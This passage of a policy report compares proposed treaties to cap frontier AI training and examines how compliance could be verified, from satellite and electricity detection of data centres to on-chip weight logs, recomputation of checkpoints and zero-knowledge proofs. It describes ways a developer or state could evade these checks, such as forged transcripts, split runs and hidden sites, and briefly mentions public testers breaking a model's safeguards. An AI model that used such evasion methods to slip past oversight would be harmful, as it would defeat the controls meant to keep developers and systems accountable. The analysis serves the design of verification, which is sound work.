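| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, some research | Existing models, small runs, narrow applications | The United States and China, by consensus | By consensus, with no fixed date |
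| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, self-improving AI, large runs without a licence | AI that meets the licence terms | National regulators, under a treaty | After two decades |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Creating AI with more computation than the limit allows | AI within the limit | Governments, through controls in the chips | Perhaps never |
| Minimum shares, AI Futures Project | Using more than a small share of computing for private development | Service to customers, published safety research | The American government, with auditors | When the government changes the shares |
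| Plan A | Secret or hurried frontier development | Slow development in the open | Each government, with others verifying | Gradually, over perhaps a decade |

Inspectors under MIRI's agreement would check that no large training run was taking place. Plan A would allow large runs, so its inspectors would have to check what happened inside each one. That would require much more detailed access, which is presumably why the plan relies so heavily on publication.

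### How a limit would end

MIRI's agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, expert consensus that its methods work, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI carefully. The first two require judgment, so the Executive Council would have to decide whether they had been met. The limit would stay if either member refused to relax it.

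A state could leave the treaty by giving 12 months' notice and citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from nuclear treaties. During that year, it would have to disable its large chip clusters or surrender them to the Council's control. The other members could still use force against it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how earlier treaties end, including the START nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once its goal is met. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. A limit on AI needs such criteria because its supporters generally want AI development to resume once it is safe.

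Finke uses four criteria to grade possible conditions for raising the limit. The most important is accuracy, meaning whether meeting a condition would mean that risk has fallen, even when companies have a financial stake in the result. The others are whether the condition preserves national sovereignty, whether everyone can verify it, and whether it has a precedent in earlier treaties.

A fixed end date is easy to verify but scores low on accuracy, since reaching the date is not evidence of safety. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the final months preparing for rapid development afterward. A period without serious AI incidents scores somewhat better. But safe behaviour by restricted systems is weak evidence about unrestricted ones, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident.

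Actual progress in safety is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy. One possible test is to pay skilled people to try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a case in which no tester succeeded on all ten tasks in 3,000 hours of work, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

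Finke recommends imposing the limit first and choosing the conditions later, because nobody yet knows which conditions would be good enough. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months and members would need time to respond if a non-member started building one.

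If governments cannot agree, MIRI's limit would continue, while Finke's would eventually lapse. Under Finke's version, a state that expected to win the race after year seven would have a reason to reject every proposed condition. MIRI's version removes that incentive but lets each leading state keep the limit in place forever, even after the danger has passed. Governments that are unsure about the risk would find Finke's version much easier to sign.

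### The case against a pause

The most obvious drawback is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep existing models and could still develop narrow systems for particular uses. Those would make up for part of the loss, but they wouldn't help a patient whose disease could be cured only with the help of a more capable general model. The rest of their case depends on the risk being as high as they think.

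Critics also worry that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. Scher and colleagues agree that this would defeat a unilateral halt. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about the United States slowing down first. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. It also says that American companies could not currently stop a determined state from stealing their best models. If they raced ahead, China might therefore get the results almost immediately, whereas a slower pace would give them time to improve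 their security. This is a fair argument for a short domestic slowdown, but by the group's own estimate China would catch up within about a year. A longer slowdown would require other countries to join, and the concern would then shift from careless developers to hidden ones.

Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. MIRI's agreement would put most AI chips in monitored buildings, track researchers and let two governments decide what everyone else may train. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This comparison is a strange one for them to use, since they do not expect anyone to align a superintelligence soon. It also offers little reassurance to a country such as India or Brazil, which would have no vote on the Executive Council whether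 the outcome was good or bad, although the draft allows the Council to add members.

A successful pause could make a later collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If factories kept producing chips while training was paused, a large stock of unused computing power would build up. If the agreement then broke down, developers could use all of it for training, and progress might be extremely fast. Plan A addresses this by letting each side threaten to destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal. Remote switches, or placing new data centres in third countries, would make this possible. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips, which might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry. They decided against it to keep the benefits of current AI, and rely on monitoring to give enough warning.

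People who accept these arguments may still think it is too soon for strong limits. The AI Futures Project is confident in such limits only once AI can fully automate programming, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members favour strong limits now, while others see little or no benefit in starting so early. Time gained later may be more valuable because more capable AI could help with safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance which training run will reach a dangerous level of capability, and that limiting training is not enough once one has. This answer is persuasive on verification, because a later agreement has more to check, but it does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit.

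### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House announced that they would use the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Reuters reported that Washington also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

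Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely good but had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. He then ruled out the kind of agreement that MIRI proposes, saying "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

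Xi sounded closer to the treaty drafters when he called on the United States and China to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control at all times, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The leader of one of the two states that matter most was addressing loss of control, but he proposed communication and coordination, which a government can offer without giving up any training runs. China also encourages other countries to use open-source AI. Barnett and colleagues found that most plans for a halt depend on restricting the release of open models, so an agreement might require China to reverse this policy.

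The Shenzhen meeting produced a narrower understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding concerns how armies use AI and does not restrict what developers train. The details of the September incident channel were still unsettled when the leaders met.

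MIRI describes a gradual path to its agreement. Each country would first track its own chips and promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. Governments would then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and they would negotiate limits later. The September channel resembles part of that second stage. Advance notice would be a much bigger step, because each government would tell its main rival what its companies were about to build. The two countries are also still arguing about American restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Under MIRI's agreement, they would have to give inspectors a list of every large cluster and approve each other's medium-sized training runs.

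## How much of a training run can be seen from outside a data centre?

Satellites, electricity records, sales figures and informants can find most large data centres, but they often miss small ones, and they reveal very little about the work inside either. These limits matter because a list of declared chip clusters is useful to a rival only if the rival could notice a missing cluster. Each government would also want some idea of what the declared sites do between inspections.

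### Which check fails first

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a facility can be before each kind of check stops working. They argue that inspectors must control any group of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement. Inspectors would therefore have to prevent forbidden work on chips in monitored buildings, make sure newly made chips go into monitored buildings, and find chips that are already elsewhere.

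They think that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would stay manageable under a lower limit. Inspectors check each known chip individually, whatever the limit is, and can cut the power to the whole building if doubts remain. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track each chip, or halt production in the worst case. Finding existing chips would get harder, because smaller buildings would start to matter, and these are numerous and look ordinary.

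The argument about known chips is a little too simple, because switching them all off guarantees that nobody trains on them but also ends the permitted uses that may have persuaded states to sign. The ranking still seems right, since an inspector who has doubts about a known building can at least inspect it again.

If every new chip goes into a monitored building, inspectors only have to find the hidden chips once, when the agreement begins. That is a reason to start tracking chips early, because each year of untracked sales adds to the number they would have to find. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite searches, but none includes an assessment of how small a building would have to be to escape detection.

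### Satellites, electricity and other physical traces

Satellites can find data centres because the chips produce so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and operators cool sites of that size with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

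A site a tenth of that size, with 1,000 H100-equivalents, does not look unusual, because it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that the smallest data centre satellite searches can find is about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Besides the reasoning about cooling, they rely on a test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The test included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

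Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures from more angles, but they too see only the outside of a building.

Electricity records can expose a data centre that looks like a warehouse. Data centres draw a high, steady load around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at some hours than at others. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The US government's energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. A container with 100 chips draws only about as much as a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. A state can also generate power on site, which leaves no utility records.

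The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. An eavesdropper outside might see occasional downloads and uploads, but the operator can stop even those by disconnecting the site from the internet. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can detect cooling machinery underground, where cameras are useless. Someone has to place these sensors close to the site, so they can help to confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

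### Following the chips and the people

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Several modest sites may be able to train one model together, so finding a single suspicious building might not be enough.

Sales records are a good starting point for outside observers. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

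It is much harder to find out where a chip is than who owns it. Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of large data centres, which it checks against permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites in it hold about 15 per cent of the chips, or 3 million. Epoch AI can name an owner but not a building for at least 12.7 million chips. These figures overstate how well hidden the chips are, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public sources. A government could ask the owners where their chips are, but it could not rely on honest answers from owners in a rival state, whom it would most want to ask.

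The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could get around some checks by renting data-centre capacity in another country. It describes a possible remedy: a developer would notify a government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm that the developer had done so before providing access. This would catch a developer who failed to give notice, provided the supplier was honest.

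Informants are the only outside source that can describe the work done inside a data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. But an inspectorate cannot count on someone coming forward, and smaller sites employ fewer people who might. A government hiding a few hundred chips could choose every employee for loyalty.

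### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

How much these gaps matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Suppose that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and that a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then contributes 3.456 × 10²¹ FLOP, so:

number of chips = size of the run ÷ (3.456 × 10²¹)

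A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, needs about 145,000 H100s. They would draw roughly 145 MW, which is very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, needs only about 290 H100s and 0.3 MW.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours |
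| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10²³ | 290 days |

In 100 days, the smallest site that satellites can pick out could therefore do about 35 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows, and it would pass the limit on the third day. Even if better satellites could pick out sites with 1,000 chips, a slightly smaller site could still pass the limit in little more than a month.

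*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) says in its summary that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents and nobody actively hides them. The chip threshold is hard to apply, because fewer chips can complete the same run if they work for longer. Drafters therefore have to guess how long a cheat would let a run take before they can tell whether satellites would catch a run that needs a given amount of computation.

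Some proposed limits are high enough for satellites to be useful. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and a single site with that many chips would be obvious from above. A 2025 plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 2,900 H100s over the same period, well below the number that satellites can detect. States could choose a limit high enough to monitor by satellite, but it would permit runs 1,000 times larger than MIRI considers safe enough.

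MIRI's draft agreement relies on declarations and chip tracking instead of satellites, but the chip count would have to be extremely accurate. The 290 chips needed for a forbidden run are about one in 70,000 of the world's frontier AI chips. An audit that found 99.99 per cent of those chips worldwide would still miss about 2,000, enough for about seven such runs at once if they were as fast as H100s.

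The limit could still be useful despite a gap this size. Anyone who cheated would have to hide the chips and keep the staff quiet for months, and the resulting model would have used less training computation than dozens of existing ones. Even a site with 10,000 chips would need more than 100 days to match the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. The gap becomes dangerous if better algorithms allow runs of this size to produce much more capable models.

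The calculation so far assumes that nobody disguises the site. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could do nine times as much computation in 100 days as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. They also describe the possibilities for concealment as very uncertain, so an agreement's drafters should treat the 10 MW floor as the best case for public methods.

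### What a known building gives away

Once analysts have found a data centre, they can estimate from its power supply and cooling how many chips it holds, and from that the largest training run it could have done. The site might not have done any training, because the chips could have been used only for inference.

A site with exactly 145,000 H100s, all busy for 100 days, would perform between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent. If one training run might have used anywhere from a tenth of the chips to all of them, the low estimate for that run falls to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest estimate is then 30 times the lowest, even though the analyst knows the exact number of chips and has assumed that a run took place.

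Measurements closer to the chips would narrow this range, but the owner would have to allow them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that could measure how much energy each chip uses and how it communicates with other chips, but could not show what the chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to fool the inspectors. They add that it might be feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while.

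Outsiders also have little direct information about the training compute of the strongest closed models. For example, OpenAI has compared Internal Model 1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison is useful only to someone who already knows Sol's size.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a rare case of outsiders getting inside access. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw internal data on training and computing power, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

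That conclusion concerns a trend, so a treaty inspector could not use it to work out how many FLOP went into any one model. Other outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic may well be right, and a treaty inspectorate would hear the same objection from every developer it visited.

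The review also covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training ended in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. METR published its report in November, after all three runs had ended.

Outsiders who see only released models can misjudge how fast AI is progressing. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the acceleration is clear once internal models are included. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that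 outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. He added that reviewers form a clearer picture when they have more access.

### Could anyone outside confirm the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses or delays in training in 2026. No treaty required these pauses or delays, so no inspectors were checking them. They are therefore a fair test of what outsiders can see for themselves.

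OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, but the company did not disclose this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported. By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit seven times in those 22 days.

A satellite probably could not have detected OpenAI's 11-day pause in training its frontier models. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI wrote that on 1 October it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models". It did not mention its service to customers, which presumably continued throughout. If so, the data centres would have kept drawing power and giving off heat, and OpenAI could have used any idle chips to serve customers. The same would be true of the pause that Heath reported in August.

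Anthropic's delay is even harder to observe because the training run had not started. In October, the company's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed that it had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to better protect the weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more detail in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that pre-training would not begin until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that the original plan was November, and that Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security.

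According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continues during the pause. Anthropic's chips are therefore still running many other jobs, and an observer watching the company's power supply would have to notice that one particular job was missing.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks, "How would anyone outside Anthropic know the pause happened?" It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pre-training begins. The post nevertheless accepts that Anthropic did move something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is reasonable, and Anthropic also had a commercial motive not to delay, since it warned investors that pauses could reduce its revenue and let competitors get ahead.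 But these reasons for trust depend on American securities law and on Anthropic's need to raise money from investors. They would not reassure the American or Chinese government about a secret government project in the other country.

Anthropic has adopted another rule that is just as hard to check from outside. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Both kinds of work run the same model on the same chips and differ only in purpose. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model.

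People inside the company could check more. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. If their terms allow it, they could compare the announced dates with internal schedules and records of what the chips have run. METR's autumn review could not have confirmed that the run stayed on hold, because the review ended on 29 October, before the month in which pre-training was due to start. Even embedded evaluators would be reading records that the company had written, and would need some way to tell whether those records matched what the chips had done.

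## How could a developer prove what a declared training run did?

A developer can hand inspectors a complete record of a training run, but the developer wrote that record. It could leave out some of the data, understate the computation or describe a different run altogether. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the developer could not easily have invented. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get it by comparing the developer's record with traces left on the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

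### Logs on the chips and a transcript from the developer

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of them, which changes with every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies this piece to the developer's storage. The moments must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint, and keeps it where the developer cannot change it. Anyone with the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the copy from the hash.

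No one can tell from the hash alone what happened in the run, so the developer has to account for the hash with a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, the training data in the order the chips used it, and the checkpoints. A piece of the weights consists of millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very difficult to construct a different transcript that leads to exactly the same numbers.

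Inspectors test the transcript by repeating parts of the training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the earlier one, train on the data listed for that segment and compare the result with the later one. Shavit took this method from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to let developers show that they had trained a particular model. Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips to confirm the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

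| Step | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips log hashes of their weights | Which weights a chip held at random moments | Nobody has disabled or forged the logs |
| Inspectors recompute segments | The listed data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next | The arithmetic is nearly repeatable |
| Inspectors match hashes to the transcript | The declared run took place on these chips | No false transcript leads to the same weights |
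| Inspectors examine a sample of chips | The developer has not withheld the logs of a large run | Inspectors know about all the chips |

If everything matches, inspectors can add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material and see how much of the training was reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft agreement would require developers to submit their training code before a medium-sized run, and recomputation would show whether the run followed that code.

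The assumptions are demanding. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. A chip maker could also help its government by building in a secret way to switch off the logging. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart estimate that on-chip logging is one to five years away, though they think it is worth attempting on existing chips. The procedure would not check chips that are exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling, which Shavit found no simple way to distinguish from training.

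### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments in a transcript is false, and inspectors recompute n segments chosen at random. Then:

chance of missing every false segment = (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of segments are false, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

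Shorter segments reduce the computation these checks need but require more storage. If a run has 80,000 training steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the run has 800 segments, and checking 300 of them means repeating more than a third of the run. If the developer saves a checkpoint after every step, 300 checks repeat less than half a per cent of it. But a checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes, so saving all 80,000 would take about 65,000 terabytes.

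The formula is also less useful for enforcing a FLOP cap, because the fraction of segments that are false can be much smaller than the fraction of computation that is hidden. A developer could carry out a month of undeclared training between two checkpoints supposedly 100 steps apart. Only one of the 800 segments would be false, and 300 random checks would probably miss it. The chip logs make up for this weakness. In Shavit's worked example, each chip logs a hash of its weights about once every ten days, so 1,000 chips would produce about 3,000 hashes during the hidden month, and none of them would match the transcript. Inspectors could also start with the pairs of checkpoints that differ most.

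Inspectors can use the same reasoning to work out how many chips to examine. Logs from before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so inspectors can catch a run only if it goes well past the limit. About 390 chips as fast as an H100, running at full speed, could take a run 10²⁴ FLOP past the limit in 30 days. Suppose those chips are among 20 million of the same speed, roughly the number of frontier chips in the world. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 1.5 million chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the 390.

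Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take up to 1,500 inspectors, more than five times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy more chips, so about 600 inspectors would be enough. If the limit and the excess were both ten times higher, a tenth as many inspectors would be enough. A low limit like MIRI's therefore takes many inspectors to check, even on known chips.

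### Could a developer fake the transcript?

Recomputation shows that the transcript could have produced the weights, but inspectors need to know that it actually did. Researchers have published attacks that fool the original proof-of-learning checks. Shavit expects the problem to be harder under a treaty, because a cheating state knows the true history of its run and may be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the run itself.

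A developer could make one long run appear to stay below the cap by reporting it as several short ones. It would claim that each short run started from random weights, when the later ones really started from the final weights of the run before. Shavit proposes a simple remedy, which is to require random starting weights to come from a known random-number generator so that inspectors could generate them again. Post-training legitimately starts from an existing model, so the developer would also have to supply the transcript of the run that produced that model.

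Other tricks involve the code or the data. Baker and colleagues describe supposed training code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Inspectors who read the code would have a good chance of noticing this. They would find it harder to spot artificial data points designed to push the weights in a chosen direction throughout training, but Baker and colleagues know of no way to make them.

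A developer can make forgery harder by logging a hash of the data and settings before the run begins, because it cannot tailor them to weights that do not exist yet. This does not work well for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run. Inspectors could still recompute updates from the model's recorded answers, but they could not be sure that the developer had fixed the data in advance. This limitation matters because the run that OpenAI linked to the Hugging Face attack was reinforcement learning.

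Nobody has proved that forging a transcript must be prohibitively expensive. Shavit leaves this as an open problem and suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart sound more confident, writing that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a training run. They are probably right about how much a genuine transcript reveals, but that does not resolve whether a developer could forge one.

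### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Two computers often get slightly different results from the same training step. Chips round each result to a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. These differences build up over many steps. Shavit's procedure therefore accepts a small mismatch between the recomputed checkpoint and the recorded one, so a developer could cheat undetected if the resulting mismatch were small enough.

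Researchers have tried to remove the mismatch. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes getting identical results from three types of Nvidia chip by sharing a log of rounding decisions. The models, which included GPT-2, were small by current standards. *Verde* (2025) instead uses software that fixes the order of operations. If two computers still disagree, a referee narrows the dispute to a single training step and then to a single operation within it. For large matrix multiplications, the main work in training, the fixed order added less than 30 per cent to computing time.

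In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used this software for a complete pre-training run. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 27.8 days on 48 H100s. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program that can repeat any of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary computer. The result has to match their record to the last bit, so a cheat cannot hide a change within an allowed margin of error.

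Training this way ran the chips at only about 5 per cent of their peak speed and was about five times slower than training with optimised standard software. At that rate, a frontier run that normally takes three months would take 15 months.

Training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is about a ten-thousandth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and MIRI's draft would not require a report for a run of this size.

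Inspectors might not need that much repeatability. OPEN-1B's steps give the same result on an Nvidia server and an Apple computer, but inspectors could use the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown may be greater for larger models. One common way of splitting a model across chips currently loses 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed when the results have to be repeatable.

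Hardware faults could also cause false alarms. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 results in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. Inspectors cannot yet tell an isolated fault from tampering. If 1,000 faults fell on different steps of a run with a million steps, inspectors making 300 exact checks would find at least one mismatch about a quarter of the time, even though the developer was honest. An agreement would therefore need a rule for how many mismatches count as evidence of cheating.

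### Proving a run without revealing it

Donaghy and colleagues could publish everything because they wanted an open model. A frontier company would not give a rival a full transcript, because it contains the weights, data and methods.

Shavit proposes using a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript. Later it brings the files into the cluster, where programs compare them with the hashes, recompute some segments and check whether the run followed the rules. Inspectors learn the result without seeing the files.

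The cluster would not have to be very large, since recomputing 1 per cent of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1,450 H100s for 100 days. Getting two rival governments to trust it would be harder, because each would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips, the software or the building. A single leak could also expose the weights of a frontier model.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have verified for themselves, combined with narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres where developers work. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately use pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training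 across many small sites and that some of the work is a state secret. This makes the estimate more credible, but it still depends on governments funding this effort and agreeing on the hardware.

The developer's own machines could also record evidence of the run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a software prototype that makes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update. It adds each fingerprint to a chain of records in which any edit can be detected, and it repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates as a check. To alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, a cheating developer would have to change many of them at once, and a repeated update would then be likely to expose the change.

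Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests on pairs of chips, it slowed training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. It almost always detected added, removed or substituted training data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It is less likely to detect smaller changes, because it checks updates by repeating each one with a probability of 1 per cent. A developer who falsified 300 updates would escape these checks about 5 per cent of the time, but one who falsified a single update would escape 99 per cent of the time.

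The prototype's main weakness for a treaty is that the program that signs the records runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That seems reasonable for their purpose of making machine-learning research more trustworthy, but not against a government with a capable intelligence service. Dedicated hardware might be harder to subvert, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that designing, certifying and installing suitable chips would take six to ten years. They add that rival states may not want to rely on the few companies that control the designs.

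They prefer zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical certificates that show a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a training step followed the declared method while keeping the weights and data secret.

In their plan, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a description of the training method before the run. During the run, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and devices installed by the inspectors record hashes of the traffic between servers. The inspectors can then pick any step and challenge the developer to prove it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and produces a certificate showing that the results fit both the declared method and the earlier hashes.

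The certificate also relies on sampling. Inspectors check 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each large calculation. If 1 per cent of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all the errors is about one in 10²⁰. The proofs can also include a running total of the FLOP used, so the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the run passes the agreed limit. This method comes closer than the others here to checking a FLOP cap directly.

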